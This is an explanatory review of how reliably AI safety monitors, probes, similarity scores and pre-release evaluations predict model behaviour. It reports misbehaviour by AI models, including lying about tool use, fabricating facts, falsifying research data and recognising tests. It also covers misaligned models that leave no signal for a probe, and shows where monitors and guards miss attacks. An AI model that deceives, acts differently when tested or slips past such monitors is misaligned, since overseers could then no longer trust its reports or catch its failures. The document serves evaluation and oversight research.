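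The researchers then set new cutoffs using about 1,000 prompts from real users. MTK's false-alarm rate on other real prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its detection rate fell too. On Llama 2, the average detection rate across twelve families of attacks dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. Many of the earlier detections had depended on a cutoff that also flagged nearly a quarter of real users' harmless prompts.

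The average also hid large gaps. For one family of attacks on Llama 2, the AUROC was 0.942, but MTK detected only 11.4% of the attacks. To see how this can happen, suppose every attack in a family scores higher than 94.2% of harmless prompts and lower than the other 5.8%. The AUROC is then 0.942, because AUROC is the chance that a random attack outscores a random harmless prompt. But a cutoff that flags 5% of harmless prompts is higher than every attack's score, so it catches none of them.

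The real scores were close to this pattern. Lowering the cutoff enough to raise the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of the attack family from 11.4% to 100%. Small chance differences in the calibration sample can therefore determine whether a monitor catches nearly all of these attacks or very few.

More than one detector had this problem. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, the detector had an AUROC of 0.85 or more on at least one sizeable family of attacks but detected less than 20% of the attacks in that family. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, no internal detector averaged more than 41.6% detection on any model, even though average AUROC reached 0.962.

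Developers of newer probes have started to measure performance directly at low false-alarm rates. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) built a probe that raises an alarm only when several passages of a conversation support it. Earlier probes often reacted to a few technical words in harmless discussions between experts. The new design raised AUROC only slightly, from 97.4% to about 98.2%, but it increased detection at a 1% false-alarm rate by about 36%. The paper reports only ranking and detection measures, so it doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated.

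### Changing the examples behind a score

Some detectors, such as MTK, score a prompt by comparing it with stored reference examples. MTK uses 800 harmless and 800 malicious examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious examples with prompts resembling one family of attacks, reset the cutoff to give 5% false alarms, and measured detection again. As a control, they replaced the same number with ordinary malicious prompts.

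| Detection of the targeted family | Original examples | Ordinary replacements | Targeted replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, changing an eighth of the reference examples raised detection of one attack family from almost none to all. But average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7% on Llama 3 and from 56.3% to 49.2% on Vicuna. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

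When a developer updates a detector's reference examples to cover a new attack, the result is a new detector, and earlier calibration curves and error rates no longer apply. Users can't tell this from a label, because "stop" looks the same before and after the update. Probabilities have the same problem unless the developer repeats the calibration.

All four language models in these experiments date from 2023 or 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than current frontier models. The attackers used published prompts and did not try to evade the detectors, so the exact percentages may not hold for a newer system. But curated instructions will differ from what users type with any model, so developers of newer monitors have the same reason to test their cutoffs on real traffic.

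One partial remedy is to give no cutoff when the calibration data can't support the requested error rates. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this by applying Learn-then-Test to a probe that predicts when a robot is about to fail. The guarantee doesn't formally apply to tasks missing from the calibration data, although error rates on those tasks stayed within the requested limits in far more runs than with two competing methods. *$D^2$-Monitor* (2026), which describes another probe, calls calibration under distribution shift a "long-standing open problem" and doesn't claim to solve it.

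### Which outputs each failure damages

Some of these failures are an argument for categories, and one is an argument for numbers. The most serious ones damage both.

| Failure | Effect on a probability | Effect on a label with a fixed cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Scores are too extreme but in the right order | Wrong until recalibrated | None, if the developer set the cutoff on raw scores |
| Harm is rarer than in the test data | Too high until corrected | Error rates hold, but fewer flags are correct |
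| Attacks score just below the cutoff | Still shows that they are suspicious | Passes them as safe |
| Real harmless prompts score higher than the calibration sample | Too high | More false alarms than stated |
| Attacks score as low as ordinary conversations | Low for attacks and harmless cases alike | Passes them as safe |

The first two failures are the easiest to repair. Temperature scaling fits one number, and the base-rate correction is a line of arithmetic. A developer with enough labelled cases and a good estimate of the base rate therefore has little reason to withhold probabilities because of these failures. Without the labelled cases and the estimate, a label based on the raw score is safer than a probability.

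Labels can miss a whole family of attacks if its scores cluster just below the cutoff. This happened on Llama 2, where an overseer who saw the scores would have found the missed family among roughly the most suspicious 8% of prompts. A middle category that sent every prompt above the 10% false-alarm cutoff to review would also have caught the whole family, without reporting probabilities.

Coarse categories and calibrated numbers both fail when real prompts differ from the calibration sample, and both can be fixed by recalibrating on harmless prompts from the service itself. Attacks with low scores are a harder problem. Any cutoff low enough to catch them would also stop much of the ordinary traffic, and recalibration doesn't change their place in the ranking. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which some misaligned models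 leave no signal for a probe to find and so can't be detected by a probe with any output format.

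## What similarity scores can predict

Developers train a probe on cases labelled safe or unsafe, so it is clear what its score should predict, even if the score is badly calibrated. A similarity score isn't trained to predict any particular outcome. If two models have a similarity of 0.7, an overseer might want to know whether one would mark the other's work too generously, or whether both would miss the same attack. To estimate the probability of either, someone would have to collect many pairs of models with known scores and count how often each happened.

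### How CAPA measures shared mistakes

CAPA, a score devised by Goel and colleagues, measures how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. Suppose two models answer the same 100 four-option multiple-choice questions, and each gets 80 right. Both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10. They choose the same wrong option on 6 of those 10, so they agree on 76 questions.

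Two unrelated models with the same accuracy would both be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%. With three wrong options to choose from, they would pick the same one a third of the time. The agreement expected by chance is therefore

$$c_{\text{chance}} = 0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.653$$

and the score is

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{0.76 - 0.653}{1 - 0.653} \approx 0.31$$

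An older measure called error consistency counts any question that both models get wrong as agreement, and would give 0.38.

For each question, the full version of CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for every option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. CAPA therefore depends on confidence as well as similarity, and a low score can mean that two models differ or only that both are unsure. For example, suppose two copies of a model always give the right option 70% and each of the three wrong ones 10%. Their observed agreement is 0.52 (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), and the agreement expected by chance is also 0.52, so their CAPA is 0.

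### Judges that favour similar models

Developers often have one language model judge another's answers. To test whether these judges favour models like themselves, Goel and colleagues gave 39 models the same 8,707 questions twice, with and without answer options. They calculated CAPA from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

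One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. Across all the judges, the average correlation between CAPA similarity and the marks they gave was 0.84.

Much of that correlation comes from accuracy, because better models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble capable judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Similarity therefore accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in marks that accuracy does not explain. Some of this may not be favouritism, since multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of how well a model writes free-text answers.

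To correct the marks, a developer would subtract a fixed amount for each unit of CAPA. In Goel and colleagues' regressions, that amount was 0.41 for one judge and 1.15 for another, so no single correction fits every judge. A developer could estimate the correction for one judge, using questions with known answers, and then check it on models left out of the estimate. Until someone does that, the evidence supports only a warning against using the judge to compare a model that resembles it with one that doesn't. Excluding the judge's own family of models isn't enough, because the effect also appeared between families.

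### Similar supervisors and shared blind spots

Similarity also matters when a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Goel and colleagues had models with 1 to 3 billion parameters label training data for models with 7 to 9 billion, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, and they gained most on tasks where they differed most from their supervisors. The correlation between CAPA and the gain was −0.85.

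Holding constant the gap in accuracy between the two models weakened the correlation to −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation. That is enough to prefer the less similar of two equally accurate supervisors, but not to forecast the gain. There is some evidence for why dissimilarity helps. The supervisor correctly answered some questions that the stronger model got wrong even after training on the true answers. The model trained on the supervisor's labels got 42.2% of these questions right, so it must have learned those answers from its supervisor.

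Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. They warn that AI overseers may increasingly share blind spots with the models they oversee. They haven't shown that similarity causes any of these effects. Showing that would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

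For two monitors that give yes-or-no verdicts, a similarity score can be converted exactly into a risk. If each monitor misses a share $m$ of attacks, and their CAPA on those attacks is $\kappa$, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \kappa\, m(1-m)$$

Two monitors that each miss 10% of attacks will both miss 1% if $\kappa$ is 0, 3.7% if it is 0.3 and 8.2% if it is 0.8. These figures hold only if the evaluator measured CAPA on the attacks themselves, and an evaluator with labelled attacks can count how many both monitors miss. A CAPA score calculated from exam questions is a reason to do that count, but can't replace it.

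### Measures that disagree with one another

CAPA compares models' answers. Dozens of other measures compare their internal activations, and the results depend heavily on which measure researchers choose. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested 24 of these measures in *ReSi*, using models with a known reason to be alike or different. For example, they trained some models on correct labels and others on random ones, then checked whether each measure rated models with the same training as more alike.

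No measure did best throughout. CKA, a popular measure that compares how two models arrange the same inputs relative to one another, ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for models of networks such as citation graphs. Even for language models, its success depended on what was being predicted. Among versions of the language model BERT trained to classify film reviews, CKA correlated with differences in the models' predictions (0.48) but not with differences in their accuracy (−0.06).

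Small technical choices can matter as much. Two of the measures differ only in how they rescale the activations beforehand, but on one graph model, one had a correlation of 0.63 with differences in predictions and the other −0.18. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of these measures, notes that the measure that did best on average in a similar test ranked anywhere from 1st to 18th across individual models and datasets. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) still describes the measures' performance as "very task-dependent".

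Replacing the number with a label doesn't solve this, because the label still depends on how similarity is measured. *Have I Solved This Before?* (Margraf, Cui and Hähner, 2026) compared 38 datasets, mostly pictures of defects in manufactured materials, using six similarity scores. If "high similarity" means a score above 0.7, about 5% of pairs qualify when the score comes from a neural network's description of the images, and 99.9% qualify when it comes from the frequencies of patterns in the images.

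### Whether similarity predicts transfer

The same study tested whether similarity predicts how well a solution to one problem works on another. For each dataset, Margraf and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to build a series of image filters that marks the defects. They then applied each series to the other 37 datasets, which gave 1,406 transfers. They scored each transfer on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

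All six similarity scores, together with the filters' performance on their original images, explained 4% of the variation in how well typical filters transferred and 5% for the best ones. Similarity was about as weak at separating the transfers that worked from those that failed, which is all a category has to do, even though a transfer counted as a success if it scored just 0.05. The pseudo-R² was 0.052, where 0 means that the predictors add nothing to the overall success rate. Several of the relationships were statistically significant, but with 1,406 observations even a very weak one can be.

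These were simple image filters, so the figures provide little direct evidence about language models. A limitation that applies more widely is that most similarity scores are the same in both directions, while transfer need not be. The 1,406 transfers involve only 703 distinct pairs of datasets, and the score can't explain why a solution might carry over from A to B but not from B to A.

Something similar happens when developers train language models to show a trait. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models to show one trait at a time, from a list of 24, and measured the effect on the others. Making a model spiteful changed its reasoning style far more than training its reasoning style changed how spiteful it was. Forecasts of trait A's effect on trait B, based on B's effect on A, had a rank correlation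 with the actual effects of only 0.18 when models were trained on examples and 0.56 when they were trained with reinforcement learning.

### Measuring movement towards a trait

Similarity to a direction chosen for one particular behaviour has a better record. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced persona vectors to monitor and predict how fine-tuning (further training on new examples) changes a model's character. To build one, a researcher records the model's activations while it plays a trait such as evil and while it plays the opposite, then subtracts one average from the other. After scaling the result to length 1, the researcher has a direction $d$. The projection

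$$\Delta s = (\bar h_{\text{after}} - \bar h_{\text{before}}) \cdot d$$

then measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model's average activations, $\bar h$, towards the trait.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, independently tested whether an "evil" vector could detect emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, for example on risky financial advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. For each of four small models, they used four training datasets to fit the relation between the projection and the share of misaligned answers. They then tested the fitted relation on 468 snapshots saved during training on three other datasets, and counted a snapshot as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

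The evil vector missed 3.7% of the dangerous snapshots and falsely flagged 25.5% of the safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.939. This is strong evidence that a similarity-like score can predict behaviour on new data. However, the vector's direction may matter less than this result suggests. The total distance the activations had moved, in any direction, ranked the snapshots slightly better (AUROC 0.959), although it missed 24% of the dangerous ones at its cutoff.

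Nghiem and colleagues' monitor combines movement along seven trait directions. It missed 1.8% of dangerous snapshots and falsely flagged 2.0% of safe ones. Using several traits helps because models with similar scores on a single axis can behave very differently. Two training runs of a Llama model had moved almost equally far along the main axis of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%.

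The fitted relation was less reliable when the training method or the model changed. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on models trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights while keeping the original ones fixed. When they trained all the weights instead, the monitor still ranked snapshots well, with an AUROC of at least 0.92, but its old cutoff missed more than a fifth of the dangerous ones. The monitor transferred well to one larger model, Phi-4, but missed every dangerous snapshot on another, Qwen 14B. After they recalibrated it on Qwen 14B, it missed 16.4%.

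Persona directions can also vary with the training data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found no direction shared by all models and datasets, and the directions for code and financial advice had an overlap of only 0.03. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that in a 32-billion-parameter model, the cosine between the model's movement and the persona direction changed sign when researchers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Nghiem and colleagues saw no such reversal in their smaller models. A developer who changes the training method therefore has to check even the sign of the relation.

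Predicting behaviour before any training takes place is harder. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, averaged a model's activations over a training dataset and added the result to the untrained model's activations as it answered questions. The datasets looked harmless but secretly encouraged a preference for an animal, place or politician. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

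| How often the model names its favourite as | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction in three cases out of four, which is impressive given that keyword searches and a language model reading the data found nothing. But an overseer who treated 22% as the probability of a pro-Reagan answer would have been badly misled. Wang and colleagues also tried a range of strengths for the added activations and reported the best result. Someone who doesn't yet know the outcome may not be able to pick the best strength.

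### From a score to a forecast

To turn a similarity score into a usable number, a developer has to define a checkable outcome, fit the relation between score and outcome on past cases, and test that relation on new models. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, took these three steps using evidence other than similarity scores. Their outcome was whether fine-tuning a given model on a dataset would significantly increase a particular failure, such as deception, by more than harmless training does.

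Chen and colleagues used four signals to forecast whether training on a dataset would produce a particular failure. Two were a language model's ratings of how coherently the dataset encouraged the failure and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. The other two were how often the failure had emerged in earlier training runs and how prone the model was to it before training. They fitted a logistic regression on 12 weaker models to combine the signals into a probability, then tested the forecasts on five stronger models and on datasets, all held back from the fitting.

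The fitted model's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.801, an expected calibration error of 0.05 and a Brier score of 0.134. About 22% of the test cases led to the failure, so always forecasting 22% would give a Brier score of about 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four signals and asked for a probability, ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than that of the constant forecast. The signals were enough to rank the cases, but the probabilities needed the fitted model. Those probabilities apply only to the outcome that Chen and colleagues chose, which was how models answer multiple-choice questions about misbehaviour.

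Trying the same training on other models is another way to forecast its effects. In Hunter and colleagues' experiments, results from other models were the best predictor of how training one trait would affect the others, with a rank correlation of 0.71. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, which was given only descriptions of the traits and the experiment, reached about 0.35.

All this takes a lot of data. Chen and colleagues' forecasts stopped improving at around 1,000 outcomes. About 60 training runs would provide that many if evaluators checked each run for all 16 failures in the study. Correcting a judge's marks for similarity should take less data, but the developer would still need a good number of models with known true accuracy. With only three or four, the score can support little more than "do not use this judge for this model."

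## Whether evaluation suites predict behaviour after release

Some evaluation suites measure what a model can do, and developers use the results to assign capability levels that trigger safeguards. Others measure how often a model misbehaves, and the people deciding whether to release it need to know if that rate will hold with real users. A developer can test this by recording a forecast before release and checking it afterwards. OpenAI researchers did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They scored the forecasts coarsely, by whether each kind became more or less common, and also as numerical rates.

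### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replaced purpose-built test prompts with conversations that people had already had with an earlier model. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from the earlier model's conversations. Keep everything that came before each message and discard everything after it.
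2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Have a grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions, check the response for each kind of misbehaviour.
4. Use the share of responses that the grader flags as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare.

Eleven of the 20 categories concern disallowed or sensitive content, such as hate or help with self-harm. The other nine mostly concern dishonest behaviour, such as inventing the result of a web search. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

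The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. People were already using GPT-5.4 by then, but the new forecasts were still blind because nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

### Forecasting the direction of change

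Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a suite of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses this suite in its release decisions, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The suite covers nine of the content categories, giving 27 comparisons over three releases.

In 13 of these comparisons, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of changes this large.

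Extremism accounts for part of the gap between the simulation's 92% and the suite's 54%. Three of the suite's six misses were in that category, where no model failed any of the difficult prompts, so the suite predicted no change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the suite seven.

An overseer also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation got the direction right in 20 and the suite in 16. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation got 8 right and the suite 9, so neither did much better than chance. The simulation's accuracy when it predicted a large change is a more useful measure. By the published rates, it predicted 12 large changes and got the direction right in 10.

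### Forecasting the rate

Over 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI, which means forecasting 15 cases per 100,000 responses when the true figure is 10. But the rates ranged from about one case per 100,000 responses to several hundred, so a forecaster could get a high correlation just by knowing which behaviours are common. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied widely in quality:

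| Cases per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low. It was also below GPT-5.2's actual rate, which suggested the problem would shrink, but the rate tripled.

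The simulation's average score was also no better than that of a forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 (p = 0.66), although the simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories. The score measures how probable the observed counts were under each forecast, so large errors on common behaviours such as fabricated facts weigh heavily. Where the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 categories. It also beat rates estimated from Challenging Prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but the researchers don't treat that result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

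Sorting the same forecasts into classes shows that some decisions need little accuracy. Suppose an overseer calls a behaviour rare below 10 cases per 100,000 responses, common above 100 and occasional in between. The simulation classified 16 of the 20 behaviours correctly. Assuming no change would have classified 15 correctly, because most behaviours stayed in the same class. Coarse forecasts can therefore score well more because behaviour changed little than because the method is good.

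How much a forecast error matters depends on how far the forecast is from the limit. If the limit is 100 cases per 100,000, the calculator-hacking forecast leads to the right decision despite its 21-fold error, since both 1.7 and 35.2 are well below the limit. The sexual-content forecast of 92 was only 16% too low, but it leads to the wrong decision because the actual rate was above the limit. An overseer who sees the rate and the method's usual error can tell that 92 is too close to call, which the label "below the limit" would hide. The label "rising" wouldn't settle the matter either, since extremism rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and was still below 5 cases per 100,000.

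### Why the forecasts missed

Williams and colleagues then simulated GPT-5.4 on its own users' conversations. This removed any difference in what people asked, so the remaining errors must have come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors remained. With a perfect imitation of the ChatGPT environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the system serving real users, and they have since fixed it.

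Even occasional large errors are a problem until new forecasts confirm that the repair worked. As OpenAI points out, an overseer who sees a predicted jump in some behaviour can't be sure whether the jump is real or an artefact.

The true rate also changes over time. For a typical category, it varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this. The researchers suggest using only the most recent conversations, but no single figure can be right for every week.

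Agents that edit files and run other software are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. For coding agents inside OpenAI, the researchers had another language model imitate the software's replies. They gave this simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past replies and read-only access to the network. A judge model then tried to pick the real continuation from a pair. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. When the simulator didn't have these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

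OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) combines this method with coarse severity levels from 0 to 4. In simulations of the same 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI reports as 53% fewer. With counts this small, the 95% interval from chance alone is about 30% to 69% fewer. The result is therefore much stronger evidence that Astra had fewer flagged responses than that it had half as many.

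### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't see private ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The correlation between forecast and actual rates fell to 0.65, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. Errors were far larger in the six categories most closely related to agents, which is unsurprising because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

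Using these older conversations hurt the coarse forecast as much as the rate estimates. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat identified the better of two models in a given category only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The estimated rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A method can get a rate's order of magnitude right and still be wrong about which model is better, because successive models often differ by less than the method's error.

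Sheahan and Carroll also had GPT-5.4 look for any misbehaviour in responses from 15 models made by four companies. Anthropic researchers had tested 11 of these models with Petri, a tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings of those 11 were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). This may mean that ordinary chats reveal something about serious risks, or that common faults, such as overconfidence, dominate both scores. Sheahan and Carroll say they can't tell which.

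### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

Most suites contain difficult prompts in proportions that their designers chose, so a failure rate is a poor guide to how often users will see a failure. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the difficult harassment prompts and 6.7% of those on sexual content, but after release, sexual content was nearly twice as common as harassment.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. They propose multiplying each failure rate by how common the topic is in real use:

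$$\text{expected frequency} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, and prevalences from WildChat. The products they print for the last two rows don't match the rates beside them, so the last column below gives values recalculated with their formula.

| Topic | Failure rate on the benchmark | Share of real queries | Expected failures per 100,000 queries |
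|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 901 |

The failure rates differ by a factor of 9, but the expected frequencies differ by a factor of more than 800. An overseer deciding how many incidents to prepare for would plan very differently after seeing the last column.

Yu and colleagues note that the weighting preserves the ranking of models. This must hold within one topic, because every model's failure rate gets the same multiplier, but an overall ranking can change. Suppose model A fails 2% of prompts about sexual content and 20% of those about self-harm, while model B fails 4% and 10%. B has the lower average failure rate, 7% to A's 11%. But at the prevalences in the table, A would produce about 129 failures per 100,000 queries and B about 242. A category such as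 "safer of the two" therefore depends on the weights too, even if they aren't reported. Weighting by frequency alone also treats a self-harm failure as no worse than a failure on sexual content.

The formula also assumes that a model fails as often on real requests as on benchmark prompts about the same topic. Yu and colleagues offer their figures as an illustration, not a prediction of actual rates. In Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0% on the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the formula gives a rate of zero whatever the prevalence. But after release, the graders found 11.4 cases per 100,000 responses.

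### Shortcuts in agent-safety tests

Weighting cannot fix a test that measures the wrong thing. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) examined three datasets for testing guards, models that approve or block AI agents' actions. They first checked whether crude rules that ignore an action's meaning could predict the right answers.

In a public sample from LinuxArena, a collection of recordings of agents working on software systems, attacks tended to use shorter commands. Ranking 576 recordings by average command length alone gave an AUROC of 0.910. Because of this, a guard's high score on this dataset is weaker evidence of understanding, though the result doesn't show that any guard uses command length.

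On AgentDojo-Traj, a rule based only on whether each tool's uses were mostly safe or unsafe had an F1 score of 0.901 on familiar kinds of work and 0.495 on a held-out kind, where most of the tools were new. A developer who tested only on familiar work would badly overestimate how well such a rule performs on unfamiliar work.

A third dataset, AgentHarm-Traj, shows how much a score can depend on what the evaluator counts. One guard's F1 score fell from 0.902 to 0.719 when each conversation had equal weight instead of each step, although its verdicts were the same. Harmful conversations averaged 7.3 steps and harmless ones 1.65, so counting steps makes harm look more common, which raises F1. A guard that blocked everything would score 0.836 by steps and about 0.54 by conversations, so the tested guard beat that baseline by more when conversations were counted.

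Demirkiran and Ernstberger also edited 64 steps from AgentDojo-Traj in ways meant to leave the agent's action unchanged. Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked steps 11.5 percentage points more often when they replaced tool names with meaningless codes, and 8.3 points less often when they reworded the tag that marks text from outside sources. Its measured accuracy was 73% on the original steps, 62% with the codes and 82% with the reworded tag. These differences came entirely from false alarms, because it blocked every unsafe step in all three versions.

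The same edits changed GPT-5.6 Luna's verdicts by about one point or less. Some of Haiku's reaction may also have been reasonable, since an unfamiliar tool name is a fair reason for caution. But the experiment already used the coarsest possible output, "block" or "allow", and changes in wording still affected it.

### What zero failures can show

An evaluator who sees no failures at all might want to report "pass" and leave out the number. But the strength of that result depends on the number of runs. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent run, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

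$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 test runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%. At that rate, a service that handles a million similar requests a day might produce 1,000 failures daily. After only 30 runs without a failure, the rate could be as high as about 10%, but the label "pass" would not distinguish this result from the first.

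The limit applies only to situations like those in the test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra falsified data in none of 20,000 runs when the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, which puts the limit for this version at 0.015%. Without the explanation, it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, more than ten times that limit.

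Deployment simulation has the same difficulty with rare events. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure is at least that rare would take 30 million conversations without the failure.

### Forecasting rare behaviours

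In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study rare failures without waiting for one to occur. A model's answers vary, so a prompt that usually gets a refusal may get a harmful answer once in a million attempts. The researchers estimate the probability of a harmful answer for every prompt in a small test set and look at how quickly the highest values rise as the set grows.

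Jones and colleagues found that if the probability for the most dangerous prompt is $10^{-k}$, $k$ tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of one in a million ($k = 6$) and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 ($k = 4$), the factor is two-thirds. The forecast is then $k \approx 2.7$, or about 0.2%, for 10,000 prompts and $k \approx 1.8$, or about 1.7%, for 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test set.

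The experiments tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using two Claude models from 2024 and the versions of both from before safety training. Most of them measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes much less computation than sampling many answers and judging each. When 900 prompts were used to forecast how likely the worst of 90,000 prompts was to produce the harmful answer, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

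Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the rest must have been very far off. About a third of all forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

Accuracy to within a factor of ten is too coarse for the cutoff formula if the cutoff is close to the forecast, but it is enough to distinguish a worst case of one in a billion from one in a hundred. A test with no observed failures can't do that. However, the method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source. Attackers who adapt to the model's refusals would break that assumption, and so would a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

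### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that leading models distinguish tests from real use well above chance. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from each traditional suite, 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. These results strongly support building tests from real conversations.

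A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. In the alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the suite. How often a model recognises a test without writing it down is unknown.

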